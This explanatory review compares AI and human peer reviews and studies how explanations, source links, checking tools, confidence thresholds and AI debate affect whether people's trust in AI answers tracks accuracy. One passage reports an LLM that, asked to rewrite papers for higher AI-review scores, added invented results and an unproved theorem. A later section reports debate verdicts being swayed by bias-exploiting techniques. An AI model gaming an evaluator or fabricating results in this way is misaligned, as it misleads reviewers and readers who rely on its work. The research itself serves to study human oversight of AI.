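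The researchers split the reviews into 2,960 individual criticisms, and 45 scientists from matching fields spent 469 hours rating them. The scientists first decided whether each criticism was correct and clearly stated. If so, they rated its significance from 0 to 2, and if it was at least marginally significant, they decided whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. The last column of the table shows the share of criticisms that were correct, fully significant and well supported. The scientists also picked the best and worst human review of each paper.

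| Reviewer | Correct | Significance (0–2) | Enough evidence | Good on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

The AI reviewers' criticisms were correct 6 to 10 percentage points less often than the top-rated human's, but their correct criticisms were more often important. This put GPT-5.2 clearly ahead of the top-rated human on the combined measure. The other two models' leads could easily be due to chance.

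The top-rated human is a demanding comparison because the scientist who rated the criticisms also picked the best review, usually out of three. But the limit on length probably favoured the AI reviewers. The researchers told the models to raise at most five significant issues and support each with quotations, and warned that experts would check their claims. The human reviewers had no such instructions and averaged 8.8 criticisms per review, compared with 4.2 for the models.

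Leaving out weaker criticisms raises a reviewer's score on the combined measure. A human reviewer who makes five excellent criticisms and five about typos scores 50 per cent, but she would have scored 100 if she had sent only the excellent ones. Kim and colleagues consider the limit a stricter bar for the AI and say that averaging within each paper removes the imbalance. Averaging stops long reviews from dominating the results, but it doesn't remove the advantage of being selective.

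The top-rated humans made more good criticisms than GPT-5.2, although a smaller share of their criticisms were good. Their reviews received 544 ratings that were good on all three measures, and GPT-5.2's received 259. Both totals count some criticisms twice, because two scientists rated about a third of the papers. So an author who wants as much useful advice as possible would have got more from the best human reviewer, while one with time to read only five points might have preferred GPT-5.2.

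The raters knew which reviews were AI-written because their rating sheet named the reviewers "AI Reviewer 1" and so on. Even without those names, the format of the AI criticisms, a headed claim followed by annotated quotations, would have identified them. If scientists mark down work they know is AI-written, as evaluators did in many of the labelling experiments, the AI reviews deserved higher scores than they got. But the neat quotations may also have made some incorrect criticisms seem correct.

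Even this careful checking depends on judgement. When two scientists rated the same criticisms, they agreed on correctness 85.8 per cent of the time. Much of that agreement could be due to chance, because most criticisms were correct, and two people who each rated criticisms "correct" at random about nine times in ten would agree roughly 80 per cent of the time. The scientists agreed 59.9 per cent of the time when rating significance on three levels.

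### Where impressions and checks agree

The AAAI survey and the expert ratings cover different fields and models, so their numbers aren't directly comparable, but they agree on several points, including errors. AAAI's respondents thought AI reviews were more likely to contain technical errors, and Kim and colleagues' scientists found more errors in them than in the best human reviews. The scientists' written comments suggest how these errors arise. In 37 comments, they noted that the AI had called something missing when it was in the paper. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, wrote that a study of future air pollution in China had not corrected a known bias in climate models, but the manuscript described the correction, with an equation.

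A more common complaint, with 54 comments, was that the AI didn't know what was normal in the field. GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for not publishing enough detail for outsiders to reproduce its analysis. The scientist who rated this criticism agreed that the details were missing but called it irrelevant, because experiments at CERN normally keep such material internal. A reader from another field could easily have found the criticism convincing.

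Both studies also provide evidence that AI reviewers notice things people miss. In the survey, 46.6 per cent of reviewers and their overseers said the AI review raised concerns that a human would have struggled to catch. Kim and colleagues estimate that about 26 per cent of the AI criticisms appeared in no human review of the same paper, and the scientists rated 81.8 per cent of those as correct. Some came from reading the authors' code, which one scientist admitted rarely doing because it takes so long.

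The studies seem to disagree about whether AI reviews focus too much on minor issues. AAAI's respondents thought they did, whereas the scientists in Kim and colleagues' study rated the AI criticisms as more significant than the human ones. The instructions probably explain much of this difference, since AAAI's system wrote a detailed list of weaknesses and Kim and colleagues' models had to choose five.

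The scientists' overall impressions also differed from their ratings of the individual criticisms. After rating everything, they said which AI reviews were at least as good as the best human review of the paper. GPT-5.2's review was judged at least as good on 48.6 per cent of papers, so the scientists preferred the human review slightly more often than not, even though a larger share of GPT-5.2's criticisms had been good on all three measures. The other two models had about the same share of such criticisms as the top-rated human, but their reviews were judged at least as good on less than a third of papers.

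Kim and colleagues treat the overall impressions as confirming the detailed scores, since GPT-5.2 led the other models on both. But the two measures disagree on how AI reviews compare with human ones. The scientists may have given the human reviews credit for making a greater number of useful points, which would be sensible, or they may have marked the AI reviews down because AI wrote them. The data aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

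The gap is larger when an AI system judges the criticisms. Kim and colleagues built an automated benchmark in which an LLM rates criticisms on the same three measures. The LLM rated 88.9 per cent of GPT-5.2's criticisms good on all three, while the scientists rated 60.0 per cent good. The figures were 75.5 and 53.1 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5, and 53.4 and 50.2 per cent for Gemini 3.0 Pro. The benchmark used 78 papers instead of 82 and a slightly newer version of the reviewing software, but these differences can hardly explain the 29-point gap for GPT-5.2.

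An earlier check tested whether LLMs could substitute for the scientists as judges. Claude Opus 4.7, one of the models tested, agreed with the scientists about whether a criticism was correct 87.9 per cent of the time, slightly more often than they agreed with one another. But a judge who called every criticism correct would have agreed with them almost as often. When most of the items are good, a judge can therefore be too lenient and still show high agreement.

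### Acceptance decisions as a standard

Most reviews also give a score, which researchers can compare with the conference's decision to accept or reject the paper. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) compared the two for ICLR 2026, where a commercial detector had classified 21 per cent of 75,800 reviews as fully AI-generated. The assigned reviewers had submitted these reviews, unlike AAAI's AI reviews, which came from a purpose-built system.

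Among the 8,015 papers with at least one human review and one AI review, the average human score predicted acceptance with an AUC of 0.822, and the average AI score with an AUC of 0.710. Part of this gap probably arises because most papers had more human reviews than AI reviews, and averaging more scores reduces noise. Among the 1,850 papers with at least two reviews of each kind, the AUCs were 0.798 for human scores and 0.751 for AI scores.

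The comparison is also circular because the people who decided on the papers saw the scores. A score could predict a decision because it had influenced that decision. This applies to both kinds of review, but perhaps not equally. If decision-makers gave less weight to reviews that sounded like ChatGPT, AI scores would predict decisions less well even if they were more accurate.

Even without this circularity, acceptance would be a weak standard. In 2014, the NeurIPS programme chairs, Cortes and Lawrence, sent about a tenth of the conference's submissions to two independent committees. As they report in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), the committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers, or 26 per cent, compared with about 36 per cent expected if both had chosen at random. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

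NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees disagreed on 23 per cent of the papers, and that a different committee would again have changed about half of the list of accepted papers. ICLR is probably no more consistent. *The Review Lottery* (2026) used ICLR's records to simulate pairs of committees with three reviewers per paper, and its estimate for 2021 matched the NeurIPS result.

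The 2014 experiment also shows roughly how well an independent opinion can predict a decision. The two committees' average scores correlated at 0.55. If scores are normally distributed and a committee accepts the top quarter of papers, the other committee's scores would predict its decisions with an AUC of about 0.77. The human scores at ICLR did better than this, which suggests that they predicted the decisions partly because they influenced them. The AI scores had an AUC of 0.710, fairly close to what a second expert committee might achieve, although the AI scores also had some influence on the decisions.

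Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees could agree and both be wrong, for instance if both accepted the papers with the most references. As a standard independent of the reviewers, they used the number of citations each paper had received after seven years, which is a rough measure of merit. Among accepted papers, citations had almost no relation to the reviewers' scores. Among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, those with higher scores tended to get more citations, so the reviewers seem to have been better at recognising weak papers than at ranking good ones.

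AI reviewers can look more reliable than human ones because they agree with each other more often. Baumann and colleagues had GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 score 60 ICLR papers, and the two models' scores correlated at 0.49, compared with 0.18 for pairs of human reviewers across the whole conference. Kim and colleagues found that two criticisms of a paper by different AI reviewers made the same point about 21 per cent of the time, compared with about 3 per cent for criticisms by different people. An editor who sees two AI reviews raise the same objection may take the second as confirmation, but both models could have made the same mistake.

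Baumann and colleagues also tested AI scores without relying on decisions or citations. They gave an LLM each of the 60 papers with its AI review and asked it to rewrite the paper to get a higher score. The LLM ran no new experiments, but the AI reviewers' scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale. The researchers inspected five of the papers whose scores had risen most and found mainly more confident abstracts and longer lists of contributions. However, one of the five had gained a section of invented results, and another a theorem without a proof.

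## What brings credibility closer to accuracy?

Unlike experts reading a peer review, most people who use a chatbot have neither the expertise to check its answers nor a document to check them against. Designers have tried to make the AI system itself more helpful to these users by adding explanations, links to sources, warnings, or a second AI that argues the other side.

Many of these remedies change how much people believe overall, but fewer help them tell right answers from wrong ones. In signal detection terms, a good remedy raises $d'$, while one that only makes people more trusting or more wary shifts $c$. Pay combined with immediate feedback raised $d'$ on Shaw and Nave's puzzles, but AI labels on headlines did not raise it. Remedies also usually take extra time or lead people to reject some correct answers.

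### Explanations and links to sources

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 Americans answered eight factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's people live in Brazil. For each question, they saw an answer from "Theta", an invented LLM whose replies the researchers had prepared with ChatGPT and Perplexity. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published rates.

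| Shown with the answer | Correct answers followed | Incorrect answers followed | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

The negative values of $d'$ come from the choice of questions. The researchers kept only questions that fewer than half of a pilot group had answered correctly, so the wrong answers often seemed more plausible than the right ones.

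Explanations mostly made people more accepting. Links made people better at telling accurate work from inaccurate work ($d'$ rose by about 0.5) and barely changed how readily they accepted it ($c$), but people who had links were still hardly better than chance.

The best design for users also depends on how often the assistant is right. When half the answers were wrong, people scored 52.6 per cent with links alone and 51.5 per cent with links and an explanation. If they followed a more accurate assistant's answers at the same rates, adding the explanation would raise scores once the assistant was right more than about 57 per cent of the time. With an assistant that was right 90 per cent of the time, people would score about 69 per cent with links alone and about 74 per cent with both.

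Three of the twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One put more than two-thirds of South Americans in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which makes it about half. People followed the self-contradictory answers 69.7 per cent of the time, compared with 83.3 per cent for wrong answers with consistent explanations. Even a contradiction that takes one division to spot evidently doesn't stop most people from following an answer, though the comparison rests on only three self-contradictory questions, which may have differed from the rest in other ways.

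Most participants (189 of 308) also never opened a link. When people did click, they followed 82 per cent of the correct answers and 63 per cent of the incorrect ones, a $d'$ of about 0.6. When they had links but didn't click, they followed 75 and 76 per cent, respectively. Clicking was voluntary, so some of this difference may be because more careful people were more likely to click. People spent an average of 2.1 minutes on a question when they clicked and 1.1 minutes when they didn't.

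A link can make an answer more credible even if nobody opens it. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (AAAI 2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own. The answers had no citations, one or five. Some people got citations to relevant web pages, and others got pages the system had found for somebody else's questions. Citations raised trust even when they were random, and five raised it no more than one did.

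People checked the citations on only 9.8 per cent of the answers that had any, and just hovering over a citation number to see the web address counted as checking. They trusted the answers they checked less than the others. Answers with random citations that people had checked averaged 7.55 out of 10 for trust, about the same as answers with no citations (7.73), so checking seems to remove the extra trust. But people may also have checked the answers they already doubted. Ding and colleagues didn't record whether the answers were right, so their results can't show how citations affect people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The random citations did, however, link to pages about other people's questions, so they gave no evidence for the answers and no good reason to trust them more.

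The effort of checking may explain why links help some people and explanations help so few. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking took less effort than doing the task alone. A completed sudoku is quick to check, but to check a fluent paragraph about the water content of human skin, the reader has to look it up, so the explanation saves no work.

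### Tools for checking an answer

Checking takes less work if a tool finds the relevant evidence, and less still if it also gives a verdict. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at the Australian science agency CSIRO, compared these options. They asked 162 people to check details that an AI system had extracted from three articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place and what it found. On average, 70 per cent of the details were correct, and the rest were plausible errors that the researchers had the model invent.

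One group had the whole article, another had the three passages that best matched the answer's wording, and the third had an LLM's explanation of whether the answer was right. The published averages are enough to estimate how each group treated correct and incorrect answers. If $h$ is the share of correct answers that people accept and $f$ the share of incorrect ones, then

$$\text{accuracy} = 0.7h + 0.3(1-f) \qquad\qquad \text{acceptance} = 0.7h + 0.3f$$

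The group with the whole article had an accuracy of 85.7 per cent and an acceptance rate of 71.5 per cent, which gives an $h$ of about 0.91 and an $f$ of about 0.26. The table shows the results for all three groups. The times cover only correct judgements.

| Material for checking | Seconds per answer | Correct answers accepted | Incorrect answers caught | Trust in the AI (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
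| Whole article | 45.8 | 91% | 74% | 4.1 |
| Three passages | 33.0 | 84% | 81% | 4.3 |
| LLM's verdict | 25.4 | 98% | 41% | 5.4 |

The LLM's verdict saved the most time, but people who had it missed most of the errors. Their trust in the AI that had extracted the details rose, while trust in the checking material was about the same in all three groups.

On these estimates, $d'$ is about 2.0 with the article, 1.9 with the passages and 1.8 with the verdict, so people told right from wrong almost equally well with each tool. However, $c$ was −0.35, −0.07 and −1.16 respectively. The passages made people slightly too sceptical, and the verdict made them far too accepting. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, so a researcher who looked only at accuracy would have missed these shifts in $c$.

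The verdict might even be the best choice for an accurate system. If 95 of 100 answers were correct and people behaved the same way, they would make about 5 errors with the verdict, 10 with the article and 16 with the passages. But with the verdict, they would miss 3 of the 5 wrong answers.

The experiment's design also put the verdict at a disadvantage. Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct. In fact, the same small model, GPT-OSS-20B, wrote both the answers and the explanations. It was told to justify each answer, though it sometimes objected anyway. An independent checker told to look for errors would probably do better. The harm was mostly in lists and summaries, such as a study's main finding. On simple facts, such as the study's location, the three groups were about equally accurate.

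Evidence also helped people more than verdicts did in a Google DeepMind study that used a real checker. In Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), *Human-AI Complementarity*, people judged whether sentences from Gemini's replies were accurate, with help from an AI that searched the web. They relied on the AI too much when they saw its verdict, reasoning and confidence. When they saw only the search results and quotations it had found, they were more accurate than without help where the AI was right and no less accurate where it was wrong, which is an improvement in discrimination. But as people got better at the task, the evidence stopped helping, and the more leading kinds of help made them worse.

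Offering several possible answers instead of one verdict doesn't reliably bring credibility closer to accuracy. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgements from 416 people on eight sets of tasks, such as deciding whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. One kind of help listed up to three answers in random order, each with a reason. Another split the task into parts and filled in the ones the AI was confident about.

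Shi and colleagues took the most common answer of three raters on each item. When Claude Sonnet was wrong, these committees were right 36.7 per cent of the time without help and 20.6 per cent with the list. When Gemini was wrong, they were right 36.2 per cent of the time without help and 21.8 per cent with the split task. On items the models got right, the committees' accuracy rose by 7.3 points with the list and 11.5 with the split task. Overall accuracy therefore hardly changed (62.5 per cent without help, 61.7 with the list and 64.5 with the split task), but the committees corrected far fewer of the AI's mistakes when they had help. Shi and colleagues call these comparisons observational, so the help may not account for the whole difference.

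### The limit set by a model's confidence

An assistant could spare people some of this checking by declining to answer when it is unsure. How well this works depends on how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, simulated a model that got 25 per cent of questions wrong and whose confidence had an AUC of 0.71. To cut its error rate to 5 per cent, the model had to withhold 52 per cent of its correct answers, even though its confidence was well calibrated.

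The bell-curve formula for converting an AUC shows where such a large loss comes from. An AUC of 0.71 corresponds to a $d'$ of about 0.78, so the average confidence in correct answers is only 0.78 standard deviations above the average for wrong ones. Going from 25 wrong answers per 100 questions to 5 means letting through a fifth of the wrong answers, which requires a cut-off 0.84 standard deviations above their average. The share of correct answers that clear the same cut-off is

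$$1-\Phi(0.84-0.78) \approx 0.48$$

The model would give 36 of the 75 correct answers and withhold the other 39. It would still give 5 wrong answers, so about one in eight of the answers it gave would be wrong.

The loss depends heavily on the AUC. Yona and colleagues estimate that it is about 28 per cent at an AUC of 0.85 and falls below 5 per cent only when the AUC reaches about 0.95. In the research they reviewed, models mostly had AUCs between 0.70 and 0.85 on factual questions. Many of those models were old, such as GPT-4, but in October 2026 Shi and colleagues reported AUCs of only 0.73 for Claude Sonnet's stated confidence and 0.68 for Gemini's. Yona and colleagues conjecture that models may never be able to distinguish all their errors from their correct answers. Their argument mainly concerns models that answer from memory, and a model that can search the web may resolve much of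 its uncertainty.

One proposal is for models to give their doubtful answers instead of withholding them, but word them as doubtful. "I'm sure" would then mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again. In Steyvers and colleagues' simulation, matching the wording to the model's confidence did improve discrimination between correct and incorrect answers. But the wording can't carry more information than the confidence it expresses. A reader who ignores every hedged answer and believes every confident one would lose the same correct answers as if the model had withheld the doubtful ones, and would still believe the confident mistakes.

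People can also judge the answers the AI is least sure of. In Jain and colleagues' study, the fact-checking AI was right about 87.7 per cent of 1,918 sentences. On the 280 where it was least confident, it was right 60.5 per cent of the time, while the majority view of unaided people was right 71.3 per cent of the time. Letting people decide those 280 raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent, and giving them the evidence-only assistant raised it to 91.3 per cent. This required several people to judge each of the 280 sentences, about one in seven of the total.

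That success hasn't carried over to harder tasks. Shi and colleagues tried 260 ways of dividing the work, using different confidence signals and kinds of help. Even with the best rule for each chosen after the fact, the result averaged 0.3 percentage points below the humans or the AI alone, whichever was better. A perfect rule would have gained more than ten points, because people and models often got different items wrong, but the confidence scores didn't show when to rely on the people.

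### Warnings and answering first

A general warning takes much less work than checking answers one by one, but the warning about blurred or rotated pictures in Ventura and colleagues' skin cancer study had only a small effect. The study's five introductions, including this warning, together explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in how far people's case-by-case ratings lay from the classifier's performance, while the particular cases people saw explained about 31 per cent. The warning's effect was detectable on only about half of the six performance measures the researchers tried.

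Showing such a notice takes almost no effort and doesn't directly remove any answers. But Ventura and colleagues measured whether people's overall level of trust was appropriate for the classifier, so their results can't show whether the warning helped anyone identify a bad prediction. There is little reason to expect that it would, because someone who knows that blurring can mislead the classifier still has to judge whether a given picture is blurred enough to matter.

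Other designs make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's, so that they have something to compare its advice with and can't simply adopt the first answer they read. According to *AI Watchdog*, in tasks with a single decision, such measures have reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations have. However, three of them failed in an experiment where 373 people assessed the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, particularly among participants who don't enjoy effortful thinking. *Who Does What?* (2026), a study of the roles people give LLMs in decisions, cites work in which forcing people to think made automation bias worse.

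Reducing automation bias doesn't necessarily make people better at telling good advice from bad, either. Someone who has just committed to an answer may stick with it even when the advice against it is right, as people often did in the datasets that Berger and colleagues reanalysed.

Answering first also means doing the work that many people turned to the AI to avoid. *Is That Clear?* (2026) notes that users rate measures that encourage deliberation less favourably, even when they reduce over-reliance. It also cites evidence that questions prompting people to reason about an LLM's answer can help them spot flawed claims. This comes closer to making credibility track accuracy, and the user doesn't have to solve the whole problem first.

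### Critiques and debates

A second AI can look for faults that the user would miss. Jain and colleagues describe earlier research on CriticGPT, a model that critiques another AI's work. In that research, CriticGPT was better than individual people at finding faults, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides who is right. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed the idea in 2018, reasoning that a lie should be harder to defend when an equally able opponent can expose it. Carro, Mester and colleagues tested it in experiments with 507 people in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technical questions, such as whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic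 aircraft or supported early research. Around half of the judges started with a false belief about the general topic.

Judges were right 41.3 per cent of the time before reading a debate and 57.6 per cent afterwards. Other judges questioned a single AI adviser that argued for either the true or the false statement, and their accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent. Judges had to choose between two statements, so they couldn't raise their scores just by becoming more trusting or more sceptical.

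The gain looks large partly because the debate group started so low. The percentages imply groups of about 92 and 80 people, so chance could explain the nine-point gap between their final scores. A score of 57.6 per cent from 92 people isn't clearly better than guessing. But an earlier study of claims about COVID-19, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), also found that judges were more accurate and better calibrated after debates than after talking to a single adviser. Most of that benefit went to people who already held mainstream views.

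Carro and colleagues also combined the votes of several judges, giving more weight to confident ones. This raised accuracy from 45.8 per cent before the debate to 65.3 per cent after it, while letting judges discuss the debate afterwards added nothing. Checking a single factual claim this way takes a lot of reading, since several people had to read a debate of up to 600 words.

Keeping only the most confident judgements also discards many correct ones. When Carro and colleagues kept only judgements with confidence of at least 85 out of 100, accuracy rose from 61.3 to 75.0 per cent, but only 27.6 per cent of the judgements remained. Out of every 100 judgements, this keeps about 21 correct ones and discards about 40 others that were also correct. That is a larger loss than in Yona and colleagues' simulation, for a smaller gain.

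Persuasive writing can also sway people who judge debates. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged debates about who was guilty in short detective stories. In most of the debates, one side used padding, jargon, a logical fallacy or another technique meant to exploit a bias. These techniques shifted verdicts towards the side using them by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether or not that side was right. The study kept only debates in which the technique swayed at least one LLM judge, so typical padding may have a smaller effect.

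Speaking order seemed to matter even more. Judges were right 63 per cent of the time when the side with the correct answer spoke first and 41 per cent when it spoke second. An assistant that shows both sides of a question has to put one of them first, and that choice may affect which side the reader believes.

Some of the judges explained their verdicts in writing. Those who focused on physical evidence, rather than on motive or opportunity, were right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for the others. More skilled judges may pay more attention to physical evidence, or such evidence may have been unusually decisive in these stories. Liu and colleagues suggest testing whether directing judges to physical evidence would make them more accurate. Following that direction would take judges less time than reading a longer debate.
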